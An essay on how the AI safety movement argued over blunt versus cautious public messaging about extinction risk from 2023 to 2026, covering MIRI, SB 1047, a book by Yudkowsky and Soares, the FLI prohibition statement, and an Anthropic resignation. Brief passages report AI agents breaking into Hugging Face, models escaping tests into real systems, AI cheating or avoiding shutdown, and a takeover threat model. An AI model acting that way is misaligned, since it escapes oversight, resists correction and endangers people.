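Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile look back at the year, blamed the movement's own alarm for the backlash. CAIS, for instance, had proposed a ban on open-source models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and Meta's Llama 2 had already passed that threshold without harming anyone. The criticism of that threshold is fair. It doesn't apply to people who had warned only about superintelligence, but few readers would have made that distinction.

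### MIRI refuses to soften the message

In May 2024, the month of the Axios article, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that took the opposite approach. Its stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it, as others hoped to do.

Several people had advised MIRI's staff to be more diplomatic and save up their credibility, but the staff declined for three reasons. Many other organisations were already being diplomatic, and their employees often agreed with MIRI in private while giving the public a "watered-down version". The staff also thought that audiences know when someone is manipulating them and have gone numb to it. Most importantly, they argued that politicians would agree to something as drastic as a shutdown only if they understood that the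 alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. Otherwise, politicians would bargain any proposal down to a weak compromise. MIRI expected to lose some invitations over this approach. As a smaller step in the meantime, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the international arrangements they would need to halt dangerous development if they later decided to.

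The argument about drastic measures applies only to organisations that want them. A group that wants companies to test their models before release can persuade a politician who has never thought about extinction to require this. The disagreement over wording is therefore partly about which policies to ask for.

### The argument over SB 1047

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, urged friends who were helping to draft SB 1047 to write openly about the threat of extinction and to propose rules strong enough to avert it. Soares (2025) wrote in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that the bill they produced "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". The legislature weakened it further before passing it.

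One of the drafters thought the veto proved Soares's advice dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson from how national politicians talked about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said it would put the United States behind China, and Vance said it would protect the big technology companies from new competitors. Both thought they were dealing with red tape for an ordinary young industry, not with a claim that everyone might die, and Soares believed that mild proposals encouraged this. He thought listeners find it "fishy" when someone warns of extinction and then asks for an annual report, because a person who really expected extinction would be unlikely to respond that way.

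Soares concedes that the bill's failure fits both views. The drafter can say that the bill asked for a little too much, and Soares can say that nobody had explained why it should ask for anything. California tried only one wording, and a test of the two explanations would have required putting a milder bill and a blunter one before the same governor in the same year.

The two men's predictions may have been compatible, since the drafter was trying to pass a law and Soares was mainly trying to change what people talked about. In the discussion under the essay, Soares recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would have a better effect on the public conversation, though he added that hindsight might be colouring his memory.

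A commenter asked whom a stronger bill could have won over, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would have liked it even less. Fortune (2024) lends this some support. It reported just before the final vote that critics were already attacking the bill as the work of groups tied to effective altruism, which they accused of stifling innovation out of fear of something decades away. So the bill's mild text had not hidden the motive from opponents. Soares could reply that if opponents see the motive anyway, leaving it out gains little.

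### Plain content and rude tone

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the problem you actually believe in, not being impolite. He accepts that arrogance annoys people and can cause a backlash. A person can state the belief plainly to a senator, say that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offer to work together on other matters in the meantime.

As an example of the opposite, Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

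Whether a statement is cowardly in this sense depends on what the speaker believes. Soares objects when someone who thinks the danger is substantial talks of "unlikely but extreme cases." He would have no complaint about Rishi Sunak, who used almost the same words in 2023, if Sunak meant them. People whose views fall between these two have a harder time. One commenter, arguing from a 25% chance of disaster, could not honestly tell officials that the race "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying how it should stop. Iranian leftists had been just as sure that the Shah's regime should end, but the consequences depended greatly on how it ended.

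A former organiser for the protest group PauseAI supported Soares from experience. The organiser had once expected people who joined over other grievances to become concerned about extinction later. But when a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody acted on it, and campaigns on copyright got little attention. The organiser now wanted all messaging to lead with extinction. This is one group's failure, and a more skilful copyright campaign might have done better.

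Soares thought blunt speech was starting to work in Washington, but the commenter who had questioned him about the bill thought the Overton window had moved "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, and that his dinner took place before the release of two models that changed the mood, OpenAI's o3 and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also gave credit to reports of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown, and to the people who had taken those reports to Congress.

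His dates are weak evidence, because by the summer of 2023 Washington had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. The causes are also hard to separate, since blunt speakers can cite more capable AI as evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that this one hack had "blown the Overton Window right open".

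### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

MIRI's 2024 strategy included plans for a short, powerful book for general readers. The book came out in September 2025. A month earlier, Wong (2025) wrote in *The Atlantic* article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that the industry's apocalyptic voices were becoming "harder to dismiss".

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, all humans will die. They argue that engineers cannot specify what a modern AI will want, because they grow it by training it on data and don't design its workings by hand. In their view, a machine trained to be generally capable will pick up goals that don't match human ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so they expect the machine to remove humans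 as a side effect. As Yudkowsky had argued in TIME, nobody would survive a failed first attempt to learn from it. They repeat his call for a worldwide halt, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, which together cost over $200,000.

The book's website has a page on whether it would be smarter not to mention extinction. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for mentioning it:

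- Talking up lesser worries is dishonest, and listeners notice when an argument doesn't quite fit the person making it.
- It is probably unnecessary, since officials have responded better to frank talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes.
- Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism do little to stop superintelligence.
- There may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to this one.

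The claim about officials matters most for the dispute over wording but is also the hardest to check, because it rests on private conversations. The authors admit they have no expertise in "effective politicking".

They offered the book's endorsements as public evidence. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, called it "clearly written and compelling", and Fiona Hill, formerly of the National Security Council, called it "a serious book in every respect". In *A case for courage*, Soares explained how he and Yudkowsky collected such praise. They wrote without an introduction to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey and got few answers. Most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some officials praised the book privately. Almost everyone they reached through a distant personal connection responded well. They approached about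 seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

Five out of seven is impressive, and more informative than a page of blurbs because it counts the people who didn't help. But seven is a small number, and the authors chose whom to ask. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. The drafter of SB 1047 who had disagreed with Soares said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but still doubted that a bolder bill would have worked in 2023.

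The book sold well at first. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it had reached eighth in Apple's non-fiction chart and second in Britain, and he expected it to make the *New York Times* list.

### The reviews

Mowshowitz reviewed the book very favourably. He and the blogger Scott Alexander both recommended it to general readers, although they were less sure of its main claim than its authors were. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but described it as "such a chore to read". The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) criticised its "third-rate sci-fi" and bad geopolitics. Kraus (2025) argued in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the book's argument depended on matters nobody had yet resolved.

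The most searching criticism came from Collier, who shares the worry about superintelligence. Collier's *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the case depends on a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself so quickly that it jumps from below human level to far above it. Humanity would have a single attempt, with nothing useful to learn from earlier systems, only if such a jump occurred. If progress is continuous, people can practise on weaker AI first. Yet the book barely explains why its authors expect a jump.

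Collier also complained that their conclusions never change. In the 2000s Yudkowsky expected engineers to write AI by hand, and concluded that it would have alien values. Engineers now grow AI from human writing, and he draws the same conclusion, citing the new method as evidence. One of the book's examples of alien behaviour is "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier pointed out that jealousy is a human emotion, and that developers have since made such outbursts very rare.

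A rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, denied that the book's argument needs a fast takeoff. In the book's takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much until after it has won. The rebuttal compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where experience with spacecraft is useful but people still get only one attempt, because a miss is fatal.

The asteroid comparison shows that a single attempt doesn't require a sudden jump, but it leaves Collier's objection to the authors' certainty largely unanswered. Even according to the rebuttal, years of work on weaker systems would probably make people better at controlling strong ones. How much better is an open question, and the improvement could be anywhere from far too small to sufficient.

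This disagreement limits how many people can honestly repeat the book's title. Many AI safety researchers think that AI might take over and that humans have a reasonable chance of preventing it. Collier thought they would be wrong to promote the book just because it draws attention to the danger, since different accounts of the danger call for different policies. She said more mainstream AI safety organisations consider the proposed limit on chips unworkable and think it would wreck the world economy. *Contra Collier* answered that few people keep $200,000 of AI chips at home, and that existing tools such as ChatGPT could stay.

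### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, along with "strong public buy-in".

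Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that more than 800 people had signed by the launch. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The familiar names included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak. Among the newcomers were Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI, two evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

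Unlike the 2023 CAIS statement, which named extinction as a risk but made no specific demand, FLI's statement demands a prohibition without naming any danger. Extinction appears only in an introductory paragraph, at the end of a list that starts with economic obsolescence and includes lost freedoms and national security. This let Bannon and Rice sign for quite different reasons. But the prohibition would stop what the leading companies say they are trying to do, and FLI's list of prominent signatories does not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who all signed the CAIS statement.

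Some supporters played down the demand. In Hardin's press release for FLI, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The policy writer Dean Ball thought the problem was the demand's vagueness. He argued that any real version would need a global body with almost unchecked power, which people would not enjoy signing up to. Max Tegmark of FLI replied that campaigners had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice.

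### Asking legislators directly

The campaign group ControlAI took the blunt message to politicians one at a time. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) described the plan he had devised for the group. Policy experts had warned him that he could not talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation, and that he should stick to "current issues". Alfour disagreed. He thought most politicians had never heard the argument and needed information more than careful persuasion. ControlAI sent them unsolicited emails and explained the risk to those who agreed to meet.

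In a little over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and by February 2026, 112 had backed its campaign for binding regulation, which explicitly mentions extinction and superintelligence. The experts' warning was clearly too pessimistic. The figures are weaker evidence about Parliament as a whole, because lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. Backing a campaign is also much easier than voting for a law that a large industry opposes.

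### Polls and message tests

FLI released its statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of those polled, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. By FLI's account, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Futurism described the finding in similar terms, but Axios reported that the 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development. These are different policies, since someone who thinks superintelligence is 50 years away could support the first and oppose the second.

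Tegmark went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently calculated this figure by subtracting the 5% who liked the status quo from 100%. The remainder would include people who were undecided or only wanted rules about deepfakes. The Future of Life Institute publicised a separate poll in which nearly 70% of American voters called oversight of AI companies extremely or very important, but the reported result doesn't mention superintelligence.

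Noah Wilson tested persuasion more directly by giving 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts: a summary of experts' fears, an explanation of how AI takes its goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about gradually losing control. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of regulation.

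Wilson's study can't show that public opinion is easy to influence, as he concluded, because he had no control group and did not measure opinions beforehand. He instead asked people whether the text had changed their minds, and polite readers tend to say yes. The story about losing control scored highest, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be chance (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). He also cited the statistic Cohen's f as proof of a moderate shift in opinion, but it measures how far the four groups differed from one another.

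The larger test, by Trippenbach and colleagues, supported focusing on everyday concerns rather than following Soares's advice. Neither study followed people for months to see whether they voted differently or wrote to a politician. Earlier surveys suggest a wide gap between seeing a risk and worrying enough to act on it. Wilson cites a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey in which 22% of American adults thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely, yet 72% worried about AI little or not at all.

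In March 2026, five months after the statement, Soares discussed his book on the podcast *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026). The introduction described the open letters and warnings of a few years earlier, and how "we moved on" after people started using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. Six months later, the subject "broke the internet", as Lichtenberg (2026) put it in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

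## Two events of 2026: an argument over past caution and a resignation from Anthropic

In spring 2026, a few months before the subject reached a mass audience, people in AI safety were arguing about whether their years of careful wording had been a mistake.

### Bensinger's charge

Someone on X asked Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, what effective altruists had done wrong on AI risk. He mentioned the money and staff they had given to two leading AI companies, but he mostly criticized how they talked in public. He called them "extremely strategic and game-playing" when they should simply have said what they thought. He particularly blamed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". He said they reasoned that worried people should play down their fears to avoid looking alarmist, gain allies and influence, and save both for an important moment. But whenever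 anyone suggested that the moment had come, he said, speaking out would seem too risky.

Bensinger thought this made it harder for society to understand what was going on, because people struggle to make sense of experts whose statements serve a long and complicated plan. It is easier to understand someone who blurts out an opinion, or who plainly wants to make money or win an election.

His complaint prompted Davidmanheim (2026) to write *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, an essay on whether such plans can work at all. Davidmanheim accepted that the range of respectable opinion moves, but denied that anyone can steer it. A speaker would have to predict how listeners will react, and then how allies, opponents and journalists will react to those reactions, while all of them are making their own plans. In 2020, some American activists adopted the slogan "Defund the Police" partly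 to make milder reforms look moderate. Their opponents tied every Democratic candidate to the slogan, and the milder reforms suffered too. On AI, Davidmanheim argued that ChatGPT, not years of careful framing, had moved the debate. When the public began paying attention, the movement's official position was more hedged than its members' private beliefs. He admitted that he too had blurred the distinction between "global catastrophe" and extinction.

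This argument doesn't support being blunt for effect. It counts equally against MIRI's plan to "shatter" the Overton window, and "Defund the Police" was itself a bold slogan. Davidmanheim recommends only that people usually say what they believe, whether that is alarming or mild. He also acknowledges that planning may work better in legislative negotiations, where the audience is known and feedback comes quickly.

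The forum writer tlevin had argued in 2024 that radical proposals can make their proponents' allies look unreasonable, and that small reforms are hard to reverse and bring the larger goal closer. But tlevin knew of little systematic evidence on either side, and nobody in the 2026 dispute produced much more.

### The replies

Scott Alexander told Bensinger that the accusation was untrue. Karnofsky had publicly put his p(doom) at 50% and called the situation terrifying. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Neither had said that every plan except a pause was hopeless, because neither believed it.

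Alexander also thought MIRI was badly placed to complain about other people's publicity. By his account, it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Altman and Musk into AI, and built up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. MIRI had also warned that superintelligence would destroy the world, but investors had paid less attention to the warning. Karnofsky told a similar story in 2023, about a friend who hears that AI is powerful and misses the warning.

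Some evidence supports this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated OpenAI's founding. Bensinger called the story about MIRI a myth that spreads because it is funny. He doubted that MIRI had brought advanced AI closer, and said that the fear of doing so had constrained everything he had written in his 13 years there. Public warnings probably did interest some founders, but it is much harder to know whether those founders would have started AI companies anyway.

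The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought both men were confused about who believed what. He knew the people who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, and said they had been trying to think through the danger of misaligned AI for years. He had never felt pressure from them to play down his concerns. By contrast, he thought Amodei sincerely put the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5% and was badly wrong.

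Bensinger then took back part of the charge, apologising for seeming to condemn Open Philanthropy's staff in general. He thought many of them had very reasonable views, and he called his wording "needlessly confusing and sloppy". Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists.

Bensinger stood by what he had said about Anthropic. He argued that a company's candour depends on its average statement, weighted by prominence, rather than on the most frightening quotation a sympathetic reader can find. Amodei had given his 25% figure because an interviewer asked for it on stage, and Anthropic's front page had no banner warning the public in plain terms.

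### Hidden views or milder ones

It is easy to misjudge whether someone who sounds calm about AI is hiding a fear or doesn't have one. Bensinger himself made this mistake when he read a short review by the philosopher Will MacAskill and concluded that MacAskill thought AI development was going basically well. Shlegeris pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". As Shlegeris understood him, MacAskill put that risk at perhaps 5% and considered this far too high.

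A survey from February 2026 suggests that milder views are common. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Only nine said 70% or more. Most of these leaders could not honestly have told the public that everyone will die, but a 25% chance is still far more serious than the "potential pitfalls" mentioned in the 2015 letter.

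The survey can't settle whether anyone hid their views, because the published answers are anonymous and nobody can compare them with what the same people said in public. It also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, although one respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment quite likely. Critics also complained that the guest list favoured one part of the field over others, such as MIRI and pause campaigners.

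Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, says that his own reasoning since 2010 has led him to think that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. He is less sure once he gives weight to other people's opinions. If someone like him made a moderate public statement, a friend who had heard only the first estimate might think he was hiding his real view.

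Still, some people did hold back on purpose. In the comments under the essay, Davidmanheim said he had repeatedly been in the room when senior effective altruists talked about shifting the Overton window on AI risk. Another commenter recalled being advised to stay away from an event with British policymakers because his views sounded a little too crazy. Bensinger's best example is Amodei's advice that lawmakers, given the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks, approach them indirectly by working on more imminent ones. A low estimate of the risk would explain a calm tone, but not why someone who expected very powerful AI within a few years would call its dangers distant.

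### Whether the caution did harm

In mid-2023 a reader of LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, asked why nobody had prepared plans for convincing the public. Many of the answers had little to do with caution. Someone who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute said there had been too few people, and that communicating existential risk was one of dozens of subjects that deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. Others had expected the breakthrough to come from a lone programmer in a basement, in which case public opinion would hardly have mattered. But one organiser said the field's thinkers had sometimes discouraged broad outreach.

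Another commenter rejected the question's premise, arguing that the public debate had gone well and that 20 years of groundwork had enabled the Center for AI Safety to recruit such respectable signatories in 2023. If he was right, some of the patience Bensinger regretted had helped.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people in AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what big mistakes the field had made. Six criticised its messaging, though they disagreed about what was wrong with it. Four thought some voices were too extreme or weird, citing, for example, Yudkowsky's certainty and PauseAI's protests. David Krueger thought people were too scared to use phrases like "AI might take over". Three interviewees said the field had underrated public outreach and government policy. McLean counted only the points people happened to raise, and nobody from MIRI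 was available for an interview, which favoured its critics.

Muehlhauser defends quiet work by its results, crediting most of the concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who worked for years, largely behind the scenes. His examples include government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and the safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. His own employer paid for the strategy he is judging, and his examples are not purely quiet. Rishi Sunak announced Britain's institute in the same speech in which he read out the CAIS sentence on extinction. Muehlhauser also concedes that public writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people involved, and he wants those who expect everyone to die to argue it loudly.

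By February 2026 the summit's attendees had moved towards outreach too. When the organisers asked which kinds of work most needed more resources, advocacy and policy were among the top choices, while technical safety research came tenth out of 14. Attendees could favour this shift without thinking the earlier caution was wrong. Nobody has shown that speaking more bluntly in 2016 would have won better policies, or that it would have alienated the researchers whose goodwill Karnofsky was trying to protect.

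### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. He had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) attributed his decision to a fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automatically makes itself more capable. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

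Coxon added to the spring's argument in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is one man's testimony about AI companies, not about effective altruists in general, but two colleagues still at Anthropic backed much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, replied, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

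Hubinger, one of McLean's interviewees, had complained in his interview that the AI safety company Conjecture did outreach badly by attacking sensible proposals for not going far enough. He was not known for wanting the most extreme message.

Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg compared this with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first 48 hours. View counts don't show how many people read a post or how many were persuaded by it. Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what it considered old news, and noted that the post had frightened the singer Sheryl Crow.

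### Explaining p(doom) to everyone else

Journalists now had to explain why researchers shared estimates of the chance that AI would kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* told readers that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders heard the number as a safety alarm. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

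The article's comparison shows why people were upset, but its figures measure different things. Hubinger's "more than 10%" was for extinction within ten years, while Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Bensinger had complained in the spring that nobody outside the field knew what Amodei's phrase meant.

Some people suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. But Coxon had little to gain from a high share price because he had left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Fortune reporter complained instead that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

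In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport treated Hubinger's reply as the real scandal. Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but Hubinger's candour helped persuade him that the laboratories needed outside control. He wanted someone to intervene because people who would knowingly take such a risk were "far too weird" to trust with the technology.

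### The response in politics

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier attacked AI regulation as a gift to China, called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month, less than a year after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition. According to Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

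President Trump's response changed much more in tone than in policy. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he had told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed any robust regulation, according to Bloomberg.

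### Why this warning spread

Coxon's standing can't be the whole explanation, since Geoffrey Hinton was far more eminent and Leike was better known in the field. Coxon, though, quickly received public support from people still inside the company, which made it hard to dismiss him as one disgruntled employee.

Coxon's wording probably helped, because he said who might die and by when. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical, but Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which a stranger could read as a dispute about management. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" without saying what the peril was. But Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article was even blunter than Coxon's post, and it drew laughter in the White House briefing room.

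That summer, as PBS recalled, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from their tests and got into real computer systems, and the two companies disclosed this within about a week of each other. People were also angry about AI for other reasons. Lichtenberg cites polls in which opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026. In a later poll Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried about electricity prices. Sharma had resigned while public opposition was growing.

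The most useful comparison is with a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They wrote after OpenAI's incident and were collectively much more senior than Coxon. Yet Lichtenberg found that no earlier episode, including this letter, had produced such an immediate response from both parties. This suggests that alarming incidents and important names were not enough, and that plain words about death made a difference. The comparison doesn't prove this, because a personal resignation also makes a better story than a group letter, and Anthropic's second incident and two more months of bad news may have mattered too.

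Luck may explain much of the attention Coxon received. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, which leads them to repeat it. A chance early boost from a large account can start one. Cascades spread true and false claims equally readily, so 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

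### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Some people may respond to such warnings with violence. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, five months before Coxon's resignation, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reported that officers had found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about existential risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over a couple of years.

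PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned it, while many Reddit and Instagram users made admiring jokes. Before the attack, the Center for AI Safety had parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, because clips surfaced in which he talked of people burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

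A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone might think an attack on one of them is justified. The suspect's writings make this a plausible explanation, but they don't prove it. A young man who is already violent or troubled may be drawn to writing about the end of the world, and without it he might have found another cause. Within 48 hours of the petrol bomb, police arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house, and they reportedly had no connection with the suspect.

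Transformer compared AI safety with the climate movement, which has told the public for decades that the stakes are existential without producing the violence one might expect against oil executives. It argued that political organising gives frightened people something better to do. That is reasonable, though the suspect had already been posting in an organised group. A single arrest can't show whether blunt warnings make violence more likely. Researchers would have to compare many people who took the warnings seriously with similar people who never heard them.
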